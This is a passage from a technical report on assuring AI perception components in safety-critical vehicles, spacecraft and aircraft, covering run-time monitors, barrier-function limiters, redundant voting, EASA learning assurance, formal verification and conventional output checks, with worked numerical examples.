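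Supporters of AI-side supervision conclude that a second learned component is often the only thing available to compare the network with. They keep safety control and the watchdog, but want the components beside the model to count for part of the safety claim. Their best argument is that a supervision component has an easier task than the network. It only has to detect that the network is unreliable on a given image, for instance because the scene is unlike anything in the training data, and doesn't have to find pedestrians itself.

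A supervision component can make mistakes and still be useful. If a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and supervision flags nine in ten of those misses, the system misses one in 10,000 without warning. But the nine-in-ten rate has to hold for the images on which the network fails, and a supervision component that does well on average could still fail on those images.

A 2016 accident shows why a second view of the scene is attractive. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white-sided articulated lorry turning across its path against a brightly lit sky. The driver did not see it either. The system had already driven more than 200 million kilometres successfully. A range check would not have caught the failure. A perception path based on lidar could at least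 have given a result that conflicted with the camera's, because lidar does not depend on the contrast between white paint and a bright sky.

### Three measures that can work together

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 favors a robust architecture that tolerates failures over only improving the AI. It describes three architectural measures, two of which allow learned components.

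**A non-AI backup with detection and switching** is a more general form of the Simplex arrangement. The backup may be another controller or a power cut, and a detector decides when to use it. The detector may contain AI, but the developer then has to justify its independence from the main system.

A detector can examine the model's inputs, outputs or internal values. Checking each input against a simple range is unlikely to find gaps in the training data. For example, a vehicle's training images may include bright and dark scenes, and dry and wet ones, but no heavy rain at night. A range check would miss this gap because brightness and rainfall are each within their usual range, even though the combination is new. Images with thousands of pixels have far more such gaps than data with two variables, so engineers use learned anomaly detectors.

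A detector on the output side can compare the prediction with a fixed boundary, a boundary that moves with the situation, or another model. TR 5469 mentions a smaller network that learns from the main network's outputs and predicts how far to trust them. Internal values such as the strength of neuron activations can also help, but classifiers are often confidently wrong. Developers therefore have to work out which faults a monitor can detect, how these faults show up in operation, and what the system can usefully do after detecting one.

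A **supervision function with constraints** is a non-AI function that calculates which commands are acceptable and limits the AI to them. In this report's terms, it belongs to safety control, despite its name. For systems that cannot change state instantly, TR 5469 cites barrier functions, a method from control theory that tightens the limit gradually as danger approaches.

The braking vehicle shows how this works. Its speed is v, the distance to a stationary obstacle is d, and it needs v²/16 metres to stop. Let h = d − v²/16 be the spare distance. The barrier condition limits how fast h may shrink:

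dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designers choose the constant α. As h gets smaller it must shrink more slowly, and at zero it must not shrink at all, so the vehicle can always still stop. If u is the acceleration (negative when braking), then dh/dt = −v − vu/8, and the condition becomes

u ≤ 8(αh/v − 1)

With α set to 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the network may hold its speed when the obstacle is 45 metres away. The minimum braking is 2 m/s² at 40 metres, 4 m/s² at 35 metres and the full 8 m/s² at 25 metres. For the pedestrian who steps out at 40 metres, a request to brake at 6 m/s² passes unchanged, and a request for no braking becomes 2 m/s².

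A smaller α makes the limiter intervene earlier and leaves the network less to decide. TR 5469 warns that crude limits can make an AI component behave like the limiter, which removes the reason for having the AI. Like the Simplex check, the limiter fails if d comes from the network that missed the pedestrian.

In redundancy with voting, several models each make a prediction and a voter combines them. Because identical copies help only against hardware faults, TR 5469 suggests giving the models different development teams, labelling rules, training data, processors, sensors or formulations of the learning problem.

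The choice of voting rule matters as much as the number of models. Suppose each of three models misses a pedestrian in one out of 100 scenes that contain one, and falsely detects a pedestrian in one out of 100 empty scenes. If their errors are independent, the group's error rates are as follows.

| The vehicle brakes if | Missed pedestrians | Phantom braking |
|---|---|---|
| Any model sees a pedestrian | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 in 100 |
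| At least two models see one | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |
| All three models see one | About 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Majority voting reduces both missed detections and needless stops, but it also overrules a single model that is right. Where a miss is much worse than a needless stop, designers may prefer to brake when only one model detects something and deal with phantom braking another way.

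Independence is a strong assumption. If the models share a tenth of their misses, perhaps because none of their training data included people behind cardboard, all three miss the pedestrian in at least one scene out of 1,000, and no voting rule can correct the error. Under TR 5469, developers who rely on redundancy should therefore argue that the models have no common causes of failure, and support the argument with testing and simulation.

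According to the document, these measures can coexist or serve as alternatives, so one may be enough. The required reliability still depends on a safety assessment of the whole system. If the braking vehicle combined the measures, three models would vote on the distance, a supervision component would activate the backup when it flagged the result as unreliable, and a barrier function would limit the remaining commands. But the barrier function would use the distance from the vote, so a miss that the models share and the supervision component fails to detect would pass through every measure. A developer therefore cannot simply multiply the measures' separate failure rates.

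### SAFEXPLAIN's graded patterns

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025, built working software based on this view. Besides BSC and AIKO, its partners were the research centres RISE, for AI, and Ikerlan, for functional safety; the map company NavInfo, which supplied the automotive case; and exida development, which specialises in functional safety.

The project's main contribution to architecture is a set of safety patterns, which are reusable arrangements of components for recurring safety problems. According to CORDIS, the project aims for increasingly complex patterns for different usage levels of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). Together, the patterns should allow deep learning in any function of a critical system, whatever its criticality and its need to tolerate faults. One deliverable, *DL safety architectural patterns and platform*,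 bases the patterns on existing standards and an analysis of recurring problems, according to CORDIS.

The grades depend on what the machine learning contributes to safety. A spacecraft that approaches a satellite can illustrate them.

- At the lowest grade, machine learning gives complementary information. Conventional navigation guides the spacecraft, and a network offers the operators a further estimate of the satellite's position.
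- At the middle grade, it intervenes in safety management. The network's estimate influences whether the approach continues, but other components also have a say and can stop it.
- At the highest grade, it implements the safety function. The spacecraft relies on the network to recognise a dangerous approach and abort it.

The lowest grade resembles usage level C or D in TR 5469, and the highest resembles A1. The middle grade is harder to place. If the network's output can stop or continue an approach without a person in between, the system makes automated decisions with AI, which suggests A1 even though the network never decides alone. An assessor might therefore apply the demands of level A1 to a developer who chose the middle grade to avoid them.

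SAFEXPLAIN built its Core Demo, a small modular demonstrator, around the middle kind of arrangement, which insideHPC describes as one in which AI influences the decision but does not determine it alone. SAFEXPLAIN (2025) published the software openly. It includes a supervision block, a decision function, diagnostics and monitoring, and safety control, and it builds on ROS 2, an open framework for robot programs. The project calls its space, rail and automotive examples "toy" examples. HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025) announces the same demonstrator as a concrete reference for systems that are "safe by construction". Toy examples can show that the blocks fit together, but they may be too simple to serve as that reference.

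### A docking approach under Safety Pattern 2

AIKO's docking case uses Safety Pattern 2, in which AI has this partial influence. A camera photographs the target satellite, and a network estimates its pose (its position and orientation relative to the spacecraft). According to AIODP's *Towards safely automating space mission operations* (2023), this is difficult because the images are grey and usually low in resolution, the light changes, and the background may be empty space, the Earth or another object in orbit.

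In the following example, the spacecraft is 10 metres from the satellite and approaches at 5 centimetres per second. The camera takes five images a second. The table shows what each block has to exchange with the others. The figures and fault reactions are illustrative, not AIKO's settings.

| Block | What it receives | What it sends | What it does when another block reports a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
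| Inference | Camera image | Pose with a time stamp, to supervision and the decision function | Nothing by itself; the decision function may ignore its output or safety control may restart it |
| Redundant inference | The same image or one from a second camera | Its own pose, to the decision function | Continues, and may become the only source of a pose |
| Supervision | Image, pose and some internal values of the model | A trust score for this pose, to the decision function | Marks its score as invalid if diagnosis has found the camera faulty |
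| Diagnosis | Status and timing of the camera, processors and programs; recent poses | The name of the faulty part, to the decision function and safety control | Combines the new report with its own findings to narrow down the cause |
| Decision function | Both poses, the trust score and the diagnosis | One pose, or a signal that no valid pose exists, to safety control | Drops the affected pose, and sends "no valid pose" if none remains |
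| Watchdog | Regular signals from the decision function and other programs | An alarm, to safety control | Keeps its own time and does not depend on the other blocks' reports |
| Safety control | The chosen pose, the diagnosis, watchdog alarms and conventional motion sensors | Permission to continue, or a command to hold or retreat, to the thrusters | Limits the approach, holds the distance or backs away to a waiting point |

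In an undisturbed cycle, the two networks estimate 10.02 and 9.97 metres. The designers have set a tolerance of 10 centimetres, so the decision function accepts both estimates and passes on their average. Safety control checks that the spacecraft is inside its approach corridor and slow enough to stop, then allows it to continue.

Now the camera image becomes noisy. The estimates spread to 9.6 and 10.3 metres, and the trust score falls because the image no longer resembles the training data. Diagnosis finds random brightness changes even in the black background and identifies the camera as the likely cause. The decision function reports that it has no valid pose. Safety control can predict the distance for a short time from the last good pose and the spacecraft's measured motion. If no valid pose arrives within, say, two seconds, it stops the approach.

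A delayed frame looks normal, so the networks produce two poses that agree and the supervision component accepts both. But the image is two seconds old, and the spacecraft has moved 10 centimetres closer since it was taken. Diagnosis has to detect the delay from the time stamp. If the decision function also stops sending, the watchdog raises the alarm. Supervision cannot replace diagnosis or the watchdog, because the image does not show how old it is.

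In another test, someone alters the weights of the first network, and its estimate jumps to 8.7 metres while the second still gives 9.97. The camera is working normally. With only two networks, their disagreement alone cannot show which one has failed, but at 5 centimetres per second the spacecraft cannot have moved more than a metre between two frames. Diagnosis therefore identifies the first network as faulty, and the decision function drops it. The spacecraft could continue with the second network, but it has lost its redundancy, and cautious designers would keep the spacecraft at its current distance until someone restores that redundancy.

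An error that grows slowly is harder to handle. If a reflection on the satellite makes both networks overestimate the distance by one millimetre more in each frame, the satellite still appears to approach, but at 4.5 centimetres per second instead of 5. After a minute the error has grown to 30 centimetres, yet the estimates agree, the motion looks possible and diagnosis finds no faulty component. Supervision might notice the reflection. If it doesn't, safety control needs its own distance measurement to intervene, for instance from a laser rangefinder, because otherwise it assesses the approach with the wrong pose. Not leaving the decision to the AI alone therefore gives some protection, but how much depends on what else safety control can measure.

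### What AIKO tested

AIKO ran the docking system on an NVIDIA Orin AGX, a compact computer for robots and vehicles, and demonstrated it live at an event hosted by BSC. During the demonstration's simulated approach, diagnostics detected the injected sensor noise, delayed frames and model perturbations. AIKO says safety control also continuously assessed whether docking was still feasible.

The result supports the modest claim that supervision, diagnosis and safety control can run together on a computer of this kind and react to faults their designers expected. The project studied whether they react in time in a separate timing analysis. The Orin matters to the project because powerful processors like it share memory and other resources among many programs, which makes their timing harder to predict than a simple controller's.

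AIKO's account does not report the number or strength of the injected anomalies, the detection rate, the false-alarm rate or the reaction time. A system that detects every anomaly in a small test may still miss others. A team that injects 30 independent anomalies and detects them all can conclude with 95% confidence only that the system misses fewer than about one in ten. To lower that figure to one in 1,000, the team would need to test about 3,000 anomalies without a miss, and these would still have to resemble the anomalies that occur in orbit.

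The injected anomalies are also easier to diagnose because noise, delay and a damaged model all leave traces outside the prediction. An intact network misjudging a clean image of a satellite in unfamiliar light would be a better test of whether supervision can support the safety claim, but AIKO mentions no such case among the anomalies it injected.

AIKO nevertheless concludes that explainable autonomy in space is ready for deployment. A live demonstration without published rates is weak evidence for that. A mission would also need to know how often false alarms interrupt a docking, because each retreat uses some of the spacecraft's limited fuel.

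### Cars and trains

NavInfo's automotive version runs in the driving simulator CARLA and contains blocks similar to those of the docking case. According to SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025), a perception node detects lanes and objects, and a supervision node monitors the quality of this perception. A decision node uses fixed rules to combine the results, applies the braking logic and issues collision warnings. A controller then operates the simulated vehicle. Beneath these components, other software manages states and program start-up, and a health manager looks for faults.

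Because the decision node uses rules, engineers can review how the system weighs a detection against a warning from supervision. They can test, for example, that a low trust score never cancels braking for an obstacle that radar has confirmed. They can also say in advance how the system will respond to each combination of inputs, although the rules do not make the inputs more reliable.

A test also needs difficult scenes. exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) defines scenarios that developers can use to examine the intended function in the project's cases. These scenarios address functional insufficiencies more directly than the faults in the docking demonstration do, because a scenario can be dangerous even when every part works.

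In the rail case, the AI has more than partial influence on the safety function. Its networks are used to detect people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the doors, and to estimate where they are. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) states that safety-related software and deep-learning software implement the safety function together, which corresponds to the highest grade. According to insideHPC, the Core Demo's rail version has the lesser task of helping to detect anomalies in signalling or on-board diagnostics. Success in that task would provide little evidence about the obstacle detection that a driverless train needs.

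SAFEXPLAIN relied on more than architecture. It worked on ways to make redundant networks differ from each other, and *AI-FSM* (2024) sets out a development process as an annex to ordinary functional-safety management. Halfway through the project, CORDIS listed the project's results, which included methods for attaching confidence information to predictions.

### The connected dependability cage

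SAFEXPLAIN's docking system collects several outputs and leaves the final decision to safety control. Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany developed a different design for automated driving, the connected dependability cage. It aims to keep the vehicle driving after an alarm by removing a suspect model or switching to perception without AI.

It began with mostly conventional monitoring. In the parcel-delivery version by Aniculaesei and colleagues, the system used lidar to check the vehicle's braking path for obstacles. On the test track, they drove a full-size vehicle at a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the system until the vehicle stopped at least one metre short. They also filtered the lidar data until the vehicle could complete several laps without needless stops. These results are useful at low speed but do not carry over to faster traffic,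 because with the braking of the earlier example, a vehicle needs about two metres to stop from 20 km/h and 25 metres from 72 km/h.

The next version, by Aslam and colleagues in 2024, monitors the perception itself. It requires at least two different kinds of sensor to give consistent detections of each object near the vehicle's path. They tried it on a model car, with one network using camera images and another using lidar data.

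In 2026, Aslam and colleagues expanded this into a design with two monitors. One of them, the function monitor, compares the networks with each other.

1. Each network produces a list of objects with their class, position and orientation.
2. The monitor calculates a safe zone around the braking path, as in the parcel vehicle, and discards all objects outside it. This avoids alarms about a distant car that only one sensor can see.
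3. It compares the remaining objects by class, distance and dimensions. The permitted differences come from an analysis of the vehicle's hazards.
4. If the differences are too large, it raises a safety flag and starts recording data. A voter then excludes the network that deviates from the majority, and the vehicle continues with the others.

The anomaly monitor checks whether the scene resembles the training data. It is a learned component, based on networks that detect unusual images. A cyclist riding on one wheel could trigger it, even if the training data contained many ordinary cyclists. When the monitor raises a flag, the vehicle is meant to switch to a fallback that clusters lidar points and compares the clusters with simple shapes, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The design combines two of the measures in TR 5469: the networks vote, and a learned detector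 switches to a non-AI backup. If the vehicle cannot handle the situation, a human operator in a remote control centre takes over.

Majority voting creates a weakness in the fourth step. Suppose two of three networks miss the pedestrian behind the cardboard and the third detects them. The voter excludes the third network, the only correct one, because it deviates from the majority. The safety flag still records the disagreement, and a system that stopped at every flag would protect the pedestrian, but the design is supposed to avoid stopping every time. To drive on safely, it would need a rule that treats a missing object differently from an extra one.

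For the tests, Aslam and colleagues fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with lidar and cameras and drove it in a car park. They attached a poster of a car to a box and placed the box in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network picked up only scattered points and assigned no class. When the poster entered the safe zone, the function monitor detected the contradiction and the car made an emergency stop.

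Stopping was sensible because there was a box on the road, whatever the poster showed. But the car had only two networks, so there was no majority when they disagreed. The test shows that the monitor can detect a contradiction, but not that the voter can pick the right network and let the vehicle continue, which is what distinguishes this design from an ordinary emergency stop.

In the other test, a person lay on the road in front of the car. The training data contained pedestrians but none in this posture. The anomaly monitor, which used only camera images, flagged the scene and the car stopped. This is the strongest evidence for AI-side supervision in either project, because the hazard came from a gap in the training data rather than an injected fault. But it is a single scene, and the evaluation was qualitative, with no rates for missed anomalies or false alarms.

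Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately and did not validate the switch to the non-AI fallback. In the scene with the lying person, the monitor would switch to a fallback that looks for pedestrians as cylinders of certain sizes, and a person stretched out on the ground may not fit. Aniculaesei and colleagues had already found that their filter for removing ground reflections did not always separate the road surface from the relevant points. A supervision component could thus correctly detect that the network cannot handle a scene and still pass control to a fallback that detects the person no better. In that case stopping is safer than switching, but the vehicle is then no longer fail-operational.

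The team then retrained the network with the recorded images and repeated the test. The network now recognised the lying person as a pedestrian, the anomaly monitor raised no flag and the cage triggered no emergency stop. Aslam and colleagues count this as progress, because an unknown scene had become a known one. Retraining also shifted responsibility for reacting to the person from the monitor, which had stopped the car on the first run, to the network and the ordinary driving function.

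## The view that the model itself must be assured

Once a car relies on its retrained network to recognise a person lying on the road, someone has to show that the network does this reliably. Supporters of the third view think most systems end up depending on the model in this way, however many monitors they have, so they want evidence about the model itself.

A perfect monitor would reject every wrong output of the braking network and no right ones. If the network made a mistake once an hour, the vehicle would still have to stop or switch to a backup once an hour. It might be safe, but few people would want to travel in it. Only a better network can make the interruptions rarer. A real monitor makes them more frequent, because it also raises false alarms.

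Frequent interventions create hazards of their own. Hawkins (2025) works through the development of a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, and warns that braking for a sign that isn't there increases the risk of a rear-end collision and may provoke other drivers into sudden overtaking. The danger to the driver behind is the same whether a false detection or a cautious monitor caused the stop. If one needless emergency stop in 10,000 ended in a collision, the vehicle would have to make fewer than one such stop per 1,000 hours to keep these collisions below one in ten million hours, the SIL 3 figure.

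Some functions have neither an adequate check nor an adequate backup. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) examines a system from the Swiss company Daedalean that uses a neural network to detect other aircraft in camera images. A conventional monitor would need its own trusted way of finding those aircraft, and an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air to wait for a clearer image.

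These arguments show that a safe and useful system needs a good model, but not that developers can demonstrate how good a model is. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that developers can do this, because nobody fully understands how a learned component behaves.

### Learning assurance

The most detailed answer to this doubt is learning assurance, an approach the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in 2024. Developers must show that a model performs its intended function well enough, generalises (works on data it has not seen before) and is robust (keeps working in adverse conditions).

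In conventional V-shaped development, engineers work down from requirements to detailed design and code, then back up through tests of each stage. EASA's process is W-shaped because it goes down and up twice, first from data and training to verification of the trained model, then from converting that model for the onboard computer to verification of the deployed version. Hawkins's detector follows the road-vehicle specification ISO/PAS 8800 instead, but its steps are similar enough to show what the work involves.

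The developers begin by setting requirements. They define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model is supposed to work, by giving a permitted range for each parameter, such as brightness or camera blur. They also state how well the model must perform. Hawkins requires the detector to find stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of a sign, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

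A 95% detection rate does not ensure that the detector finds every sign. At 20 metres per second and 20 frames per second, the braking vehicle takes 80 frames to cover 80 metres, so the detector may miss four frames per sign on average. Four scattered misses do little harm. But a detector that finds 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never detects the other also reaches 95%, and the vehicle would drive past that sign. Hawkins leaves the system architect to specify how many detections the vehicle needs for each sign.

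EASA then asks for data that represent the whole operational design domain, are accurately labelled and can be traced to their source. The developers divide the data into a training set, a validation set to choose between versions of the model, and a test set to measure the chosen version's performance. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the other two.

Hawkins's example involves several compromises at this step. The developers have about 52,000 images from German roads, although the vehicle will drive in Britain. They remove signs that British roads do not have from the data and merge rare wildlife warnings into a single class. Too few images show heavy rain, so they create more with generative AI and check random samples. This is sensible, but it assumes that artificial rain affects the network in the same way as real rain.

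Before training starts, the developers choose the model's architecture, the learning algorithm and the acceptable error levels. They must also confirm that the model will not continue learning in operation. EASA then asks for something harder, a limit on how much worse the model may perform in operation than in development. Statistical learning theory offers a formula for this gap G:

G < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

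Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and d measures how flexible the family of models is. For a moderately sized network, d might be a million. To guarantee a gap below one percentage point, the developers would need about 124 billion images, or nearly 200 years of recording with the vehicle's camera. EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

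Verifying the trained model on the test set needs less data. About 18,000 independent images are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. However, the images must come from the conditions the vehicle will meet, and one percentage point is a wide margin for a safety function. EASA warns that if the developers change the model because of the result, they may need a new test set, since they have fitted the model to the old one.

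As part of this verification, the developers test the model's average performance and how it responds to small disturbances such as sensor noise, to rare combinations of conditions, to out-of-distribution inputs and to inputs designed to mislead it. In Hawkins's example, people who did not work on the model assemble these difficult cases, which include partly hidden signs in fog and poor light.

Engineers usually have to alter a model after it passes testing so that it fits on the vehicle's small computer. They may remove some of its connections or store its weights with fewer digits. If the network reports an obstacle whenever its confidence exceeds 0.50, a rounding error that lowers a score from 0.51 to 0.49 stops it from reporting that obstacle. Cima and colleagues therefore make it a basic requirement that performance guarantees still hold on the onboard computer. The developers measure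 accuracy again there, along with execution time and memory use. A final independent check confirms that they used the data correctly throughout.

Cima and colleagues report that the two projects between EASA and Daedalean have investigated every step of the W. Certifying an aircraft with those steps is harder than investigating them. EASA describes its 2024 objectives, which cover AI that assists people or works with them, as a first set and not as definitive guidance. EASA (2026) has since released a draft third issue that extends the guidance to advanced automation, where a person may be absent, and to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning. The comment period closed in August 2026.

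### Adding the steps to a conventional lifecycle

A company that builds brakes or railway signalling already has a functional-safety process, with defined roles, documents and reviews. Ikerlan, SAFEXPLAIN's partner for functional safety, wanted to keep that process and extend it. Ikerlan's HiPEAC webinar, *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems*, describes a direct conflict between AI development and the traditional process, in which engineers derive each part of the design from a safety requirement and a reviewer can trace the chain from requirement to code. Training an AI model produces millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement.

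Ikerlan's annex *AI-FSM* starts from a lifecycle based on the traditional V-model and adds steps, actions and technical considerations in the phases where AI needs special attention. In the braking vehicle, the watchdog and safety control would go through the company's ordinary process, while the network would also go through the added steps. EASA similarly uses a W-shaped process for the machine learning parts, alongside a conventional V for the parts without machine learning.

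An assessor who knows the V-model can easily follow such a lifecycle, which is its main practical advantage. But good process is weaker evidence for a network than for ordinary software, where reviewers can also read the code. A team can complete every AI phase carefully and still produce a network that fails to detect people behind cardboard.

### The place of monitors in two standards

ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800), first published in December 2024, applies whenever an AI element is given a safety requirement, whether the AI performs the function itself or serves as a safety mechanism for something else. A learned supervision component therefore needs the same kind of evidence as the network it supervises. Because AI applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly, the specification sets out principles from which each project builds its own safety argument, rather than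 detailed requirements for acceptable risk.

That argument can include run-time monitors. According to Hawkins, developers may meet the safety requirements through the architecture, the development process or both, as long as they argue that the chosen combination works. They must also identify architectural measures against weaknesses discovered only after deployment. So a developer could respond to poor detection in fog by adding training data or a monitor that detects fog and slows the vehicle.

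The aviation document ARP6983/ED-324 is unfinished. Its two publishers, SAE International and EUROCAE, presented a draft to the US aviation regulator in August 2025 (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and they hoped to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026 as the target.

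The draft limits risk mainly by restricting what developers may build. It allows only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, and only for functions up to level C of aviation's five assurance levels. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or neither, whereas a supervision component judges each prediction separately while the system is running. The presentation does not list run-time monitors among the draft's safeguards, but the draft leaves the existing system-level standards unchanged, so aircraft designers could still add monitors under those standards.

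The cap at level C could also make the document useful to supporters of run-time assurance. If the working group publishes it in its present form, developers will have an agreed method for a neural network inside a wrapper, which Fenn and colleagues found was missing.

### What a proof can cover

However many images the developers test, they sample only a small part of what a network might do. Formal verification can instead prove a statement about every input in a defined range. A network with two neurons shows how this works. It receives the distance d to an obstacle in metres and requests braking r in m/s²:

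r = 8 − max(0, 0.4(d − 25)) + max(0, 0.4(d − 45))

Each "max" term is a neuron that outputs zero until the value inside becomes positive. Suppose engineers require braking of at least 6 m/s² for any obstacle within 30 metres. At those distances the second neuron always outputs zero, and the first outputs at most 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the braking request is never below 6 m/s². This argument covers infinitely many distances, which testing could not do.

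Larger networks need a computer for this because each neuron can be on or off, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The program has to rule them out in large groups. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to check 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One property they checked was that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. They applied this property to 42 of the networks and proved that it held for all of them.

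The 2017 result is strong because the network's five inputs have plain meanings, so an engineer can write "directly ahead and approaching" as limits on numbers. Nobody can define a pedestrian that way in pixels, so nobody can state the corresponding theorem for the braking network. The 2017 proof also did not show that the inputs were correct. If the sensors put the other aircraft in the wrong place, the network's output still satisfies the proven property, but it is based on the wrong position.

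For perception, developers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one image and show that no change up to a certain size alters the network's answer. Newer tools can do this for image networks with millions of weights, but the proof doesn't show that the answer is correct. If the network misses a pedestrian behind cardboard, the proof may show that it also misses them in every slightly darker version of the image.

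Size is also still a problem. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues found in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that such methods could handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of changing inputs. EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness, but in 2024 it judged them limited to local evaluations.

One way around the limit is to vary a single meaningful quantity instead of thousands of pixels. Hawkins reports a check of the stop-sign detector with DeepCert, a method that combines testing and formal verification. The detector had to score at least 0.90 on a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and inaccurate positions, and it did so until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the scale used. The haze stood in for fog, in which the developers wanted the detector to perform at least as well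 as a competent driver. To conclude from this result that it does, they would still have to relate the haze scale to real visibility and measure how drivers perform in it.

Faster verification programs will extend these results to bigger networks and larger changes. They will not supply the missing definition of a pedestrian.

### Conditions that development did not cover

Supporters of the other two views reply that developers can only collect evidence about conditions they thought of. Bensalem and colleagues give a definition that makes the objection precise. A network's expected failure rate F is

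F = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The bracketed term is 1 if the network's answer N(x) differs from the true answer f(x), and 0 otherwise. O(x) is the probability of meeting that input in operation, so F depends on driving conditions as well as on the network. For classification tasks, F is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508.

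Suppose the braking network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary scenes, but one in ten when the pedestrian is carrying something large. If such people make up one in 100,000 pedestrians in the test data, the developers would measure a failure rate of about one in 10,000. Outside a furniture shop they might make up one in 100, and the same network would miss about one pedestrian in 900, even though the developers' measurement was accurate for the test data.

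Testing each condition separately does not solve this, because conditions combine. Hawkins lists six features for the stop-sign detector, including rain, fog and glare, each with three or four grades. That makes 1,728 combinations. Some will never occur, but covering every combination with one image of each of the 43 sign classes would take more than 74,000 images, and the collection has 52,000. Hawkins calls the list simplified, and it does not include snow.

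The list can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies EASA's approach to a collision-avoidance system and produces a more detailed operational design domain than earlier ones for the same use case. This is evidence for the new method, but it also shows that competent teams had previously settled for less detail, and the next team may find something this one overlooked. Conditions also change after approval, for example when a city fills with electric scooters that hardly existed when the developers collected their images.

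EASA accepts much of this objection. Its requirements for a model include monitoring the limits of the operational design domain and detecting out-of-distribution inputs. According to Cima and colleagues, any performance guarantee requires that inputs in operation follow the distribution identified during development. Bensalem and colleagues go further and recommend estimating reliability from data recorded in operation where offline verification is not enough. The evidence about the model holds only while something reliably detects when the vehicle has left the conditions the evidence covers. In many perception systems that detector is itself learned, so a developer who follows EASA's full process has two learned components to assure.

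## Whether a conventional check can recognise a wrong AI output

A conventional check avoids this extra burden because it has no learned components and engineers can review every line of it. But it has little information to work with. Safety control in the braking vehicle receives a few numbers from the network and cannot interpret the image they came from. Fenn and colleagues think simple range checking may be necessary around an AI function but may not be enough to determine whether its output is safe. Stronger checks compare the output with more than a fixed range.

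### Six checks on one output

Suppose that, 20 times a second, the network sends safety control the distance to the nearest obstacle and a brake request. The table lists the possible checks from weakest to strongest. Each check after the first rejects the wrong output that the check above it accepts.

| Check | An output it rejects | A wrong output it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Format and numeric validity | A brake request that is not a number | A request to brake at 60 m/s² |
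| Range | 60 m/s², when the brakes can deliver at most 8 | An obstacle distance that jumps from 40 to 70 metres between two frames |
| Rate of change | The jump from 40 to 70 metres | A pedestrian who stays 40 metres ahead for a whole second |
| Physical plausibility | That pedestrian, who would have to be running at 72 km/h | A phantom pedestrian who gets one metre closer with each frame |
| Agreement with another sensor | The phantom, if lidar measures free space there | A correct distance of 30 metres with a request to brake at only 2 m/s² |
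| Limit on the resulting action | 2 m/s², when stopping within 30 metres takes 6.7 | "No obstacle" and a request of zero, if the limit uses the network's own distance |

Even the weakest check is easy to get wrong. A calculation with no defined result, such as zero divided by zero, produces the special value "not a number". Every greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false, so code that rejects requests above 8 lets it through. To reject it, programmers have to write code that accepts only values between 0 and 8.

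The rate check needs an exception for new objects. When the pedestrian steps out, the nearest obstacle may change from a car 200 metres away to a person 40 metres away within one frame, and the brake request rises from zero to 6 m/s². A strict limit would reject this correct output. If the designers exempt objects that appear suddenly, the check also accepts phantom ones.

Plausibility checks can use general knowledge as well as physics. Jackson and colleagues describe "reasonableness monitors", which translate a perception system's output into simple statements. The monitors reject absurd statements, such as that a mailbox is crossing the street, but most of the dangerous errors are less absurd.

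Comparison with another sensor is the first check that adds new information about the road, but other sensors make mistakes too. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) mentions lens flare that distorts a camera image and manhole covers that cause false radar reflections. If the radar detects an object where the network detects none, the disagreement alone does not show whether the object is a person or a manhole cover.

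The two sensors can also fail together. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends using different kinds of components, but advises developers not to assume that these fail independently. Suppose camera and radar each miss one pedestrian in 200 in dry weather and one in ten in heavy rain, and 5% of the pedestrians appear in heavy rain. Each sensor then misses about one pedestrian in 100 overall. If their failures were independent, they would both miss the same pedestrian in about one case in 10,000. They actually do so in about one case in 1,900, because heavy rain affects both sensors at the same time.

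### What to do with a bad value

Detecting a bad value helps only if the reaction to it is safer than the value. If the network requests braking at 60 m/s², safety control can reject the request and pass nothing on. This is dangerous if the brake controller treats a missing command as an instruction not to brake, because a garbled request for emergency braking then results in no braking. The designers have to define a reaction to missing commands anyway, since outputs can also arrive late or not at all.

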